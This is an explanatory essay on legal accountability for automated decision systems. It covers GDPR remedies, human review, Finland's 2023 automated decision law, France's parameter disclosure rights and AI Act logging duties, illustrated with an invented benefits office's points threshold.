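A person who thinks a controller has broken the GDPR can complain to the data protection authority. Some authorities had treated such complaints as little more than petitions. According to European Law Blog (2024), the CJEU rejected that view in December 2023 and held that courts must be able to review an authority's binding decisions in full. The authority can order a controller to bring its processing into line with the law, or it can limit or ban the processing. For the lender, such an order could require a proper DPIA or end the automatic refusals, which would also help people who never complained.

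However, the authority does not have to act on every infringement. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs not always required to fine for GDPR breaches* (2024) describes a case in which a savings bank employee looked at a customer's data without permission. The data protection authority in Hesse found a breach but took no action against the bank, and the customer argued that it should have imposed a fine. The CJEU held that an authority can refrain from using its powers, for example where the controller has already taken the necessary measures.

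Article 83 sets two levels of fine. For breaches of Articles 25 to 39, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the Article 5 principles, including accountability, and of individual rights such as those in Article 22. Member states may exempt public bodies, as Germany has done. A controller can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, but ITPro's *Scope of GDPR fines to be limited under new EU ruling* notes that it can be liable without knowing that it was breaking the law, if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was wrong.

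Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial loss and for non-material damage such as distress. CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* explains that, under the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in *Brillen Rottler* (2026), any breach of the GDPR can in principle support a claim, even a breach not directly linked to processing. But the Court also confirmed in its press release (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) that claimants must show they have actually suffered damage, and that they receive nothing if their own conduct was the determining cause.

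Compensation is a weak remedy for many accountability failures because claimants must prove causation. Suppose the lender never carried out a DPIA and a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Her loss is easy to calculate, but to link it to the missing assessment, she would probably have to show that a proper DPIA would have changed the system in a way that got her the loan. The applicant with the stranger's bill has a much simpler claim, since the inaccurate entry led to her refusal.

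### Lazcoz and de Hert's case for testing human intervention

None of the Chapter IV duties mentions human intervention, but Lazcoz and de Hert argue that it should count as part of the controller's accountability. They build on work by Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, who describe the GDPR as a combination of individual rights and systemic governance.

Lazcoz and de Hert start with the origins of Article 22. In 1992, the European Commission explained the rule that became Article 15 of the 1995 Directive. It worried that decision-makers would give too much weight to the seemingly objective results of sophisticated software and abdicate their responsibilities. Lazcoz and de Hert see two kinds of lost control in this. The person affected loses influence over the decision, so the GDPR lets her contest it. The controller loses control of decisions for which it is responsible, a problem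 they think lawyers usually forget.

If human intervention is partly meant to keep the controller in charge, it is one of the organisational measures that the controller has to justify under Articles 5(2) and 24. The controller must then be able to show that its reviewers help to make the processing lawful, fair and accurate, not just that it employs them.

Lazcoz and de Hert want controllers to do this through the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 suits this because, unlike Article 22, it does not contain the word "solely", so a lender that adds a loan officer to the process still has to carry out the assessment. The lender would state which part of Article 22 applies and when people intervene, and would keep evaluating whether the intervention is meaningful. It would look at many decisions together, because a single wrong approval could be an understandable slip rather than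 a sign of automation bias. If the lender put 50 files with obvious errors into an officer's normal workload and the officer approved the computer's refusal in 45 of them, that would show that the check does not work.

A controller that gets such a result should try another division of work between people and machine. Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that if nothing helps, the decisions are in effect solely automated and Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies.

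This gives the lender a reason not to test very hard, because it would be collecting evidence that its own procedure is illegal. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge that a DPIA is mainly a self-assessment, that the GDPR only softly encourages controllers to consult the public or repeat the assessment, and that an authority may never check the result.

Lazcoz and de Hert's standard also differs from the Working Party's, which focuses on whether reviewers can and do influence the result, because it considers whether reviewers make decisions fairer or more accurate. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, whose frequent changes made the predictions slightly worse, would probably meet the Working Party's standard and fail Lazcoz and de Hert's. Yet it would be strange to call decisions solely automated when people change most of them. In such a case, the controller is more likely to have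 a problem under the fairness and accuracy principles than under Article 22.

They also go a little too far in rejecting the single case as evidence. If a log shows that an officer spent four seconds on an applicant's file, the applicant has good reason to say that nobody considered it. Testing across many files shows whether the lender's reviewers generally catch errors, but not whether they caught the error in her file.

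Lazcoz and de Hert base their argument on legal texts and earlier scholarship, and cite no trial in which a DPIA improved human review. They present their proposal as an approach to try, and accept that the law will need better remedies if meaningful human intervention proves unachievable. Its advantage over waiting for requests is that the lender can discover that a check is failing before any applicant complains.

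### What the records leave out

The applicant with the stranger's unpaid bill might ask a year later why the lender refused her. The Article 30 record would show that the lender processes identity, income and payment data about loan applicants to assess whether they can repay. That entry is the same for every applicant, including those who got a loan. It need not contain her score, the version of the model that calculated it, the threshold in force when she was refused or the bill that lowered her score. The DPIA describes how the lender expected the system to treat applicants in general, so it would not explain her refusal either.

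In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she later received from the scoring company indicated that her credit standing was very good. The CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that a court can examine the information in closed proceedings if a company claims it is a trade secret.

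A company can give that explanation only if it can still find out what its system did. The GDPR therefore implies that controllers should keep some record of each decision, but it does not specify what to keep, and the rule against storing data longer than necessary gives them a reason to delete the record. The person must also request the explanation, and Mondaq reports that a pending EU amendment would make it easier for controllers to refuse requests they consider abusive.

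Other laws contain duties specifically for decision systems. Lazcoz and de Hert discuss the proposal that became the EU's AI Act. Under it, providers (organisations that develop AI systems) would have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and monitor how they perform once in use. Providers would also have to give deployers (organisations that use the systems) information for their DPIAs. The table compares such duties with the two sets of rules in the GDPR.

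| | Article 22 rights | GDPR accountability duties | Duties written for decision systems, such as those in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they attach to | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A controller's processing of personal data, with or without human involvement | A type of system, such as high-risk AI, and its design and use |
| Who can invoke them | The person affected; an authority can also enforce the prohibition | Mainly the authority; individuals can complain or sue | Mainly a regulator; individuals usually have a smaller role |
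| When | The prohibition applies before the decision, and human intervention follows on request | Before processing starts and for as long as it continues | Before the system goes into use and while it operates |
| Remedy | A fresh look that may change the outcome; also orders, fines and compensation | Orders, processing bans and fines; compensation for proven damage; no general right to a new decision | Correction or withdrawal of the system, and fines; usually no new decision for the individual |

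## Who answers for the rules, thresholds and other parameters?

The GDPR does not require a benefits office to name the person who chose its threshold, although that person may have affected more claimants than all the office's reviewers combined. The threshold is one of several parameters, which are settings that shape outcomes across many cases. Some parameters look too technical to count as decisions.

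### What an office can set

Suppose the invented benefits office pays a supplement to people who earn less than €1,500 a month. Parliament or a ministry would normally set this eligibility rule, but the office still has to choose how its system checks who meets it. The office might use the claim form and the tax register as inputs but leave out bank statements. It might give each claim points for doubt, known as weights: 30 if the declared income differs from the tax register, 25 if another claimant has the same address and 20 if a document is missing. The system adds up the points and refuses any claim that reaches the threshold of 50.

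A woman who changed jobs in the spring and lost a payslip gets 50 points, so the system refuses her claim without anyone at the office considering it. Someone had decided that an income mismatch and a missing document were together enough for a refusal, and the system applied that decision to 100,000 claims. The office would have paid her if the threshold had been 55, or if a missing document had counted for 15 points.

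Because the settings interact in this way, an office that sets its own threshold but lets a developer adjust the weights has little control over whom it refuses. Smaller choices matter too. If the system treats any difference of more than €10 as a mismatch, it will give 30 points to many people whose employers pay in arrears. In Robodebt, the decisive parameter was the averaging rule.

### What a different threshold does

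Suppose the office's results so far came from refusing at 50 points or more, and it now refuses only at 70 or more.

| | Refusal at 50 points | Refusal at 70 points |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| Ineligible people paid | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| All wrong decisions | 6,500 | 5,300 |
| All refusals | 12,500 | 8,300 |
| Wrong refusals corrected on review | 315 | 126 |

The stricter test avoids 2,700 wrong refusals, more than eight times the 315 that review corrected. Reviewers correct 70% of the errors that reach them, so 86% of the people wrongly refused would have to request a review for it to correct 2,700.

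The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the new threshold, which adds 1,500 wrong payments, whereas correcting wrong refusals on review adds none. Even so, the new threshold reduces total errors by 1,200, nearly four times the reduction from review. Review is still useful with the threshold at 70 points, because it corrects 126 of the remaining errors.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how bad the office thinks each kind of error is, which statistics cannot settle. The stricter test avoids 1.8 wrong refusals for each wrong payment it adds, so an office that considers the two errors equally bad should move to 70 points, and one that considers a wrong payment twice as bad should stay at 50. If the supplement is worth €2,000 a year, the move adds €8.4 million to spending, with €5.4 million going to people who were already entitled to it and €3 million to people who were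 not. A finance director and a claimants' adviser could reach opposite conclusions from the same table.

A real office would not have these numbers unless its staff investigated a random sample of claims, paid as well as refused.

### Who should sign

The developer can produce the table but has no mandate to choose between its columns. A caseworker can't choose either, because they see only one file at a time, and the data protection officer is not allowed to. Parliament could narrow the choice by telling the office to pay unless it has good evidence against a claim, but someone would still have to turn "good evidence" into points.

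The official who runs the benefit is probably the most sensible person to sign off on a setting, because that official can change it, can see both kinds of error if the developer reports them, and can answer to auditors, courts and parliament. Without a signature, the developer can say they followed a specification, the manager can say they accepted a finished system, and the caseworkers can say they never saw the refusals.

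### How Finland came to legislate

Finland's 2023 law on automated decisions grew out of this problem. The country's tax administration and social insurance institution had automated routine decisions for years without a general law on the subject. *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Hirvonen, 2022) recounts that taxpayers complained about incorrect tax decisions, and that in 2018 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, whose office oversees whether officials obey the law, asked the tax administration for an explanation. In November 2019 the deputy ombudsman concluded that the automated procedure had no sufficiently precise basis in legislation and did not meet the constitution's requirements.

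One of those requirements concerns personal responsibility. Under section 118 of the constitution, civil servants are responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and anyone who suffers from an unlawful act can ask for the official to be punished. When a system decides alone, there is no official to whom this rule can apply.

Finnish public authorities had tried to fill the gap by making particular people liable. According to *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025), the immigration service proposed that the manager of its automated services be liable, but Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as merely formal and artificial. The tax administration assigned liability to "process owners", which the ombudsman found too indirect. Both objections apply well beyond Finland, because naming a manager after the fact does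 little if that person never examined the rules and could not have changed them.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions by public bodies mainly where a law authorises them. The stated purpose of the Finnish Government's September 2022 bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, was to create that legal basis. Parliament approved the bill on 23 February 2023, according to the pension insurer Varma's *Automated decision-making*, and the rules took effect on 1 May. Authorities had 18 months to bring older systems into line.

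### When a Finnish authority may automate

The law consists mainly of two amending acts, published in Finnish and Swedish in Finland's statute book (Finlands författningssamling). *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023) adds a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act on when automation is allowed. *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023) adds a chapter to the act on public information management and covers how an authority introduces and runs an automated procedure.

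An authority may let a system close a case without a human check only if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, a system can check on its own whether a claimant has reached a certain age. An official would often have to decide whether two people who share a flat run a common household, and the system could then calculate the benefit.

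The system must also apply "processing rules", which the law defines as rules that a natural person has drafted in advance. This excludes systems that work out their own rules from past cases. The acts do not mention machine learning, but Mäntylä and colleagues report that the government's explanatory material makes the exclusion clear. They contrast this with Germany, which also limits full automation to cases without discretion but allows systems that learn from data.

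Finnish officials may still use learning systems as an aid, because the rules cover only decisions that no human reviews and approves. PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, explains that the law on automated decisions does not apply when its system prepares a draft and an officer finalises it. If the officer approves every draft without reading it, the decision may still count as solely automated under the GDPR, as the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling suggests, but the Finnish duties to document and monitor the system would be hard to invoke.

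The line between routine and case-by-case decisions is not always clear. Mäntylä and colleagues describe concerns among Finnish researchers that the people who select and phrase the rules make subjective choices, and that a statute's wording does not always show whether it leaves room for discretion. The invented office's points system passes the test on learning systems because a person wrote all its rules in advance. But adding up signs of doubt about a claimant is a way of weighing evidence, which is close to what the law reserves for officials. A Finnish authority would face much less legal risk if it used the points only to decide which claims go to an official.

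### Documents, tests and named people

Before an authority starts an automated procedure, it must write down the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful. The document must explain how the authority avoids discrimination, how the system investigates a case properly, including how it hears the person, and how it gives reasons or why it does not need to. It must also give the date of approval and the name of the approver, who must check that the content is lawful. The authority must also record who performs each duty in the chapter.

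It must then test the system, before launch and after each change, and appoint a person responsible for the testing. The law defines the test as a check that the procedure matches the documentation, which would catch a programming mistake but not a bad rule. Robodebt's software would have passed because it averaged incomes as its designers intended. The safeguard against a bad rule is the approver, who in Robodebt's case would have had to sign a document stating how averaged income proved a debt.

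Once the system is running, a named person has to monitor the quality and accuracy of its decisions. If the authority finds an error that could affect outcomes, it must correct the error without delay and document the error, its consequences and the remedy. It must also use technical measures, chosen after a risk assessment, to keep the data accurate and up to date. For five years, it must be able to show which rules the system applied in each case.

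Correcting the system does not automatically repair past decisions. Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act (translated by Finlex as *Administrative law*, 2003), an authority may revoke a decision that rests on a clearly inadequate investigation or a manifestly wrong application of the law. It can do so on its own initiative within five years, but the provision requires correction only for obvious slips such as calculation errors. An authority that discovered its rule had wrongly refused 4,500 people would have to change the rule but might not have to revoke the refusals, although the documented consequences would make inaction hard to defend.

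### The deployment decision

The deployment decision, a formal decision to start using an automated procedure, is the closest thing to a sign-off on the threshold. It must state why the legal conditions are met, which provisions apply, which documents support it, when it takes effect and who made it. The authority must publish it online while it is in force and keep it for at least five years after the procedure ends. If a later change calls for a fresh assessment of the conditions, the authority must issue a new deployment decision. Every automated decision must state that it was automated and where the recipient can find the deployment decision.

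Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, says that before it signs such a decision, its staff assess, document and approve the legality of the procedure, its processing rules, the information it uses, its quality and the arrangements for monitoring it.

The required contents of a deployment decision do not include expected errors, so the invented office could publish a complete decision without disclosing that its settings refuse 4,500 eligible people. The authority also does not have to publish the rules themselves, only general information on the grounds for using automation and on other matters important to the customer's rights. The published decision would name the signatory but might not show what that person knew about the alternatives.

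### Human review, and the example of Customs

Finland allows automated decisions only if a person whose request the system refuses can ask for a full review, free of charge, from the same authority or another under the same controller. The general law forbids automating that review. The review is not required when the system grants a request in full, unless the decision affects somebody else.

Finnish Customs limits automation more than the law requires. In 2022 it made about 3.76 million decisions and automated about 3.6 million (96%) of them. With a few exceptions, its system may only accept. If the system would not accept a customs declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. The main exceptions are requests to cancel an import declaration before clearance, which the system may reject, and declarations that lapse because the customer did not act in time. Customs does not automate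 penalties or use learning systems.

Under this arrangement, the machine can wrongly accept a declaration on its own but can hardly ever wrongly reject one. A customer who paid too little duty will not ask for a review, so Customs has to look for those errors itself. It uses risk criteria and random checks to send some suitable cases to officials.

Customs also has an exception to the ban on automated reviews. Since 1 January 2024, its system may grant a request for review, but an official must still issue any decision that rejects the request or departs from it. Customs publishes separate deployment decisions for import, export, transit, and entry with temporary storage, and for certain later corrections.

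The invented office could copy this model and send all 12,500 refusals to staff. At half an hour each, that would take 6,250 hours a year, or about four full-time employees. If they caught half of the 4,500 wrong refusals, they would correct 2,250, about seven times as many as review on request. They might catch fewer, because they would see the system's points before they judged, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many would follow the system. Customs' figures show that an authority can combine heavy automation with human refusals, but they do not include how often officials disagree with the system.

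### Does personal liability help?

Officials who carry out these tasks risk criminal liability if they neglect them. The 2023 law extends this liability to public employees who are not civil servants, such as staff who maintain an authority's information systems, although they cannot be punished by removal from office. Mäntylä and colleagues explain that the duties were spelled out partly to protect staff, who would otherwise not know their obligations. They also find the liability rules rather general, because each authority still decides how to divide the tasks.

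In *Just accountability structures*, Hirvonen (2023) assesses the Finnish bill and the proposal for the EU's AI Act against research on accidents in aviation, medicine and the railways. The researchers are sceptical of punishing individuals because serious failures in complex systems usually have many causes, and a trial tends to reduce them to one person's fault. Staff who fear punishment also report fewer errors. In one study of British train companies, front-line workers were reluctant to tell their superiors about incidents and almost unanimously wanted to keep a confidential reporting system.

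The alternative in the safety literature is a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes they report but still answer for wilful misconduct and serious disregard of obvious risks. EU rules on reporting incidents in civil aviation follow this approach. Hirvonen finds no real conflict with the Finnish model as long as only the more serious acts lead to criminal liability, and notes that a just culture also depends on clear duties. The greater risk may be that personal liability remains symbolic, because several people and organisations shape each system and a prosecutor would struggle to prove who caused the harm.

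Her evidence comes from other fields, and she does not claim to have observed Finnish authorities working under the new rules. It is also more relevant to some tasks than to others. A tester who overlooks a programming error resembles the nurse or train driver in the safety studies, and an office wants that person to speak up quickly. Choosing 50 points over 70, by contrast, is a deliberate policy decision made with time to think. Asking an official to justify it in public does not punish an honest mistake, and the official can give that justification without the threat of prosecution.

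Sanctions could also apply to the organisation. Denmark can fine public authorities that breach the GDPR, whereas Finland exempted its authorities and relied on individual liability. By August 2025, according to Mäntylä and colleagues, the Finnish justice ministry was considering whether to allow such fines. Fining an authority avoids having to find one person responsible, but the fine is paid with public money and may not affect the person who chose the setting.

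### France: telling the person which parameters counted

Finland's documents mainly serve officials and supervisors. France also gives the affected person a right to the parameters. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, describe the Digital Republic Act of 2016 and a decree of March 2017 that filled in its details. A person who is the subject of an administrative decision taken on the basis of an algorithm can ask the authority for

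- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to that person's situation; and
- the operations the system carried out.

The right covers decisions in which the algorithm only assisted an official, so an authority cannot avoid it by having a person sign the decision. It does not cover private companies, and some areas of government, such as national security, are exempt. The EU Platform Work Directive creates a comparable duty for companies that manage workers through apps.

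In the invented office, the woman with the missing payslip would learn that she received 30 points for the mismatch and 20 for the missing document. She could then send proof of her new salary to show that the mismatch was innocent. Under Article 22 alone, she might have asked for a review without knowing what to dispute.

Edwards and Veale warn against expecting too much from such disclosures. A court might decide that weights are no use to someone if she would not recognise what the inputs represent, or if an old system cannot produce the weights. Nor could the woman learn from her 50 points that a threshold of 70 would have avoided 2,700 wrong refusals. She could challenge how the parameters applied to her, but would have little basis for challenging the parameters themselves.

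On 12 June 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether legislation is constitutional, ruled on the law that adapted French data protection rules to the GDPR. It accepted automated administrative decisions under several conditions. Each decision must mention the algorithm, the authority must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request, and a judge must be able to review the decision and demand information about the system. An algorithm that uses sensitive data may not decide alone.

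The Council also dealt with systems that rewrite their own rules. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, France forbids independent AI systems without human control, and whoever is responsible must be able to explain the process to the individual in an understandable way. This ban is narrower than Finland's. The French ruling seems to allow an office to use a model that it has trained on old cases, checked and frozen, if it can explain the results. Such a model does not change its rules without the office's approval. Finland would probably not allow it to decide alone, since no person drafted the rules.

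### When a vendor builds the system

Many organisations buy their systems, so the vendor sets some of the parameters and the organisation sets others. Suppose a vendor sets the points in the invented office's system and the office sets the threshold at 70. The woman with the lost payslip scores 50, so the office pays her. A year later the vendor raises the points for a missing document from 20 to 40. An identical claim now scores 70 and the system refuses it, although the office has not changed the threshold.

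The vendor can argue that it only supplies points and that the office chose the cut-off, and the office can reply that the points changed. Hirvonen cites research on railways in which companies bound by contracts blamed one another for failures. A director said each side usually insisted that the other should have acted. She also refers to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them clearly caused it.

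As Hirvonen read it, the proposal for the AI Act divided the duties between providers and deployers, then called users. The provider would answer for the product even if it had not designed the system. Users who noticed a serious incident would have to inform the provider or distributor and stop using the system.

Hirvonen doubts that this would catch harm that is small for each person but large in total. The vendor's new weight is an example. Each wrongly refused claimant loses a modest sum, no single refusal looks like an incident, and the vendor's product works as described. The harm comes from a weight and a threshold that two organisations chose separately. Hirvonen also objects to treating a public-sector decision system simply as a product, because it exercises public power.

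Under Finnish law, the authority responsible for the process must check the combination. After any change, it must make sure that the procedure still matches the approved documents, and it must make a new deployment decision if the change calls for a fresh assessment. The same rules bind private bodies when they carry out public administrative tasks. However, the extension of criminal liability to employees covers only an authority's own staff, so it does not in itself apply to a programmer who works for the vendor.

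An authority can meet these duties only if it knows what the vendor has changed. It therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the weights, notice of every update and time to test each new version on past cases before it goes live. In France it would also need access to the weights to answer a citizen who asks for the parameters and their weighting. If a vendor treated its weights as a trade secret, as SCHUFA did, the official who signed for the threshold could not explain what 70 points meant.

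## What must be recorded so that a decision can be checked later?

Because the vendor had raised the points for a missing document from 20 to 40, the office refused a claim it would otherwise have paid. If the vendor changes the weights again before the claimant asks why he was refused, and nobody has kept the old ones, the office can tell him its current rules but not the rules it applied to him.

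### Reviewability

Much of the research on accountable systems focuses on explaining the model, the part that turns data into a score. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that this focus is too narrow because problems often start outside the model. A perfect explanation of the claimant's score would show that the missing document added 40 points, but not why the vendor doubled that weight, whether the office tested the update or what its staff did with the result. Explanations also leave the person affected to make sense of a model they did not choose.

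Cobbe, Lee and Singh's alternative is reviewability, which means keeping records of the whole process, human as well as technical, so that others can check it. They take the idea from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision asks whether the body considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had its facts right and made the decision itself. It does not normally ask whether the outcome was right, and the body has no general duty to give reasons. A judge can ask most of the court's questions about an automated decision without understanding the model's mathematics, for example by finding out who chose the inputs and why. Cobbe, Lee and Singh want to examine companies' decisions in the same way, without holding companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

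At commissioning, the first of the framework's four stages, the hypothetical office would record why it wanted the system, what the system replaced, how it assessed the risks and what it agreed with the vendor, including on access to information. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy because the system belonged to another company and was protected intellectual property.

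During model building, the developer records where the data came from, how it cleaned the data, and how it trained and tested the model. These records should include choices that look purely technical, such as using students' average grade as a stand-in for success when predicting how well they will do. They should also state how the developer defined a fair result. Critics accused an American tool for predicting reoffending of racial bias because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. In practice a tool cannot meet both definitions of fairness, so the developers had in effect picked one.

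For each use of the system, the decision-making stage covers the inputs, the outputs, what staff saw and did, how the organisation told the person, and what happened next. Cobbe and colleagues say the records should show what actually occurred, since daily practice tends to drift from the manual. In the last stage, investigation, the office would record who audited the system, what they found, what the office changed as a result, and what it disclosed and to whom.

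Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the framework that Cobbe and colleagues propose also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. But they have not tested it on a working system, and it leaves each organisation to decide exactly what to record.

### The record of one refused claim

Suppose the office now has a caseworker confirm each refusal. The claimant changed jobs in April, earns €1,400 a month and has lost a payslip. A full record of his claim might look like this.

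| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data used and their source | Claim form, 12 May: €1,400 a month. Tax register, checked 13 May: €1,720, last updated 31 March. Payslip: not received |
| System version | Vendor's weights, version 8, in use since 2 May |
| Score | Income mismatch 30, missing document 40, total 70 |
| Threshold in force | 70, approved the previous year by the official who runs the benefit |
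| What the caseworker saw | The total and the proposal to refuse |
| What the caseworker did | Confirmed the refusal on 14 May, 40 seconds after opening the file |
| Reasons sent | Letter of 15 May: "We could not confirm your income" |
| Later correction | 20 June: reviewer accepted the new employment contract and removed the 30 points. New total 40, supplement paid from May |

A reviewer can redo the sum and see that the system worked as configured. The date of the register entry shows that the mismatch came from the claimant's old salary. The version number shows that the refusal depended on the vendor's update, because he would have scored 50 under the earlier weights. The caseworker may not have been careless, since the screen did not show the date of the register entry. The letter did not mention the payslip or the register, so the claimant had to guess what to send.

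A reviewer can't tell from the record whether the caseworker thought about the claim, although 40 seconds and a bare total make it unlikely. To judge whether the 40 points were justified, the reviewer also needs the vendor's reasons and the office's tests from the earlier stages. One record doesn't show how many other people the update affected, but the office could search all its records for claims that have reached 70 in the same way since 2 May. This search is possible only if the office adds corrections to its records without overwriting the original refusals.

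The office's GDPR register of processing would contain none of these entries. The version and the threshold are probably the easiest to lose, because they belong to the system, not the claimant's file.

### What the claimant may learn

The claimant could demand a better explanation than the letter gave him. Article 15 of the GDPR gives him that right for solely automated decisions, and the refusal probably still counts as one when a caseworker only confirms a bare total in 40 seconds. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the refused €10 phone contract, shows what kind of explanation he could expect.

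The scoring company told the customer, known as CK, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was insufficient. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK challenged the city's decision, and the next court appointed an expert, who said she should receive her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

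The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held that the explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how, because otherwise she could not effectively express her point of view or contest the decision. The company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Austrian court could find it enough for the company to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

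In the invented office, that might mean telling the claimant, "If the register had shown your new salary, you would have scored 40 and we would have paid you." This is more useful to him than a formula, and the office can work it out only if it has kept the weights.

CK's case also shows why the explanation must describe the calculation that produced the decision. The CJEU held that the company had to explain how it reached the result it gave the phone operator, not just the favourable one it had shown CK. A record made at the time is the best protection against an explanation that someone has altered afterwards to look better.

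Austrian law generally denied people access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A controller that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see the formula, but someone outside the company could compare it with her score.

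### Automatic logs under the AI Act

The AI Act instead requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it would cover a model trained on past claims but might not cover the invented office's system of fixed points.

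The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs. They must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. The page does not list helping a person to contest a decision. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

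For decisions about credit or benefits, the provider largely chooses what to log. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, finds that a provider could log enough for all three purposes and still be unable to say which part of the system determined a contested decision. The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to fill in the details, but its request only requires them to cover everything in Article 12, so the law and the request refer to each other.

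The resulting draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), went out for comment in May 2026. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system worked as intended. Where harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and its cause. That is a sensible way to set a retention period, but an unpaid supplement that the office can pay later may not count as irreversible harm.

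Under the Act, the provider and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that other laws, particularly on data protection, may provide otherwise, and that banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with their existing records. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years. Mahale points out that this description of the system must therefore be kept for twenty times the minimum period for the logs, which record what the system did.

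If the claimant challenged his refusal after eight months, the logs might already be gone. He could argue that six months is not "appropriate" for a benefit that people can claim and contest for longer. Finland's fixed five-year period is clearer.

The words "under their control" cause another problem, because the vendor may hold the log of the score while the office holds the log of what the caseworker did. The gaps multiply when several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, contribute to a decision. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), no single log captures the whole decision in such cases. Mahale proposes that every participant use a common identifier for the case and that the documentation name who holds which part, though no provider can arrange this alone.

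An authority will be able to demand the logs, but it will get only what the provider chose to record. People affected by these systems have had a right to an explanation under the Act since August 2026, but the logging duty does not apply to these systems until December 2027.

### Too much information

Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can hide what matters in a mass of records, an effect known as the transparency paradox. An organisation may do this deliberately, or because it never considered who would read the records. A long log can also lack the links between its entries. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy the letter of a recording duty and still fail to support human oversight. For example, a list of timestamps is of little use if it does not connect the caseworker's click to the score on the screen.

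Cobbe and colleagues suggest selecting information that is relevant to the people likely to ask for an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate to the detail they need, and comprehensible to them. In the invented office, the claimant needs a short letter, the reviewer needs the table above, and an auditor needs totals for each version of the weights, all of which can come from the same data.

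It is hard to predict what reviewers will ask later. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which people don't record something because it never occurs to them that it matters. The date of the register entry is easy to overlook for this reason. Since a record like the one above takes only a few lines per claim, it makes sense to include more detail there and be more selective about raw technical logs.

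### Logs as personal data

The record contains the claimant's income, employment history and a suspicion about his honesty. At 100,000 claims a year, these records form a database that would do serious harm if it leaked, and that the police might want to search. The records also show how long each caseworker spends on each file. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encrypting the records, limiting who can open them, and logging everyone who does.

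An office can also store less. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that keeps a hash of each request to a language model and each response, but keeps the full text only if the user asks. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. A reviewer can use it to prove that a document the office still holds is the one the system used, but can't use it to recover the contents of a deleted document. For a refused claim, the office therefore needs to keep the actual data for at least as long as the claimant can challenge the decision. After that, it could delete the claimant's details and keep the version, score and outcome for checks on the system as a whole.

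*AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, treats the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs as a legal baseline for deletion schedules. That gives an office a reason to keep logs for that long, but it should not treat the minimum as the right period for every decision. A claimant whose evidence is deleted after six months gains little from the added privacy.

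### Records made to look good

Organisations write most of their own records. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) observe in *A relationship and not a thing* that developers can choose which features and consequences of a system to document. Developers may also have reason not to look for problems, because a company can be liable for failing to act on dangers it knew about or could have foreseen.

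Automatic logs make it harder to alter records afterwards, especially if the organisation gives an outsider the hashes as it creates the logs. Someone still chooses which fields to record, though. The office could truthfully log that a caseworker confirmed every refusal and leave out what the caseworker saw. A law or standard that specified the fields would limit that choice, but most high-risk systems have no minimum list.

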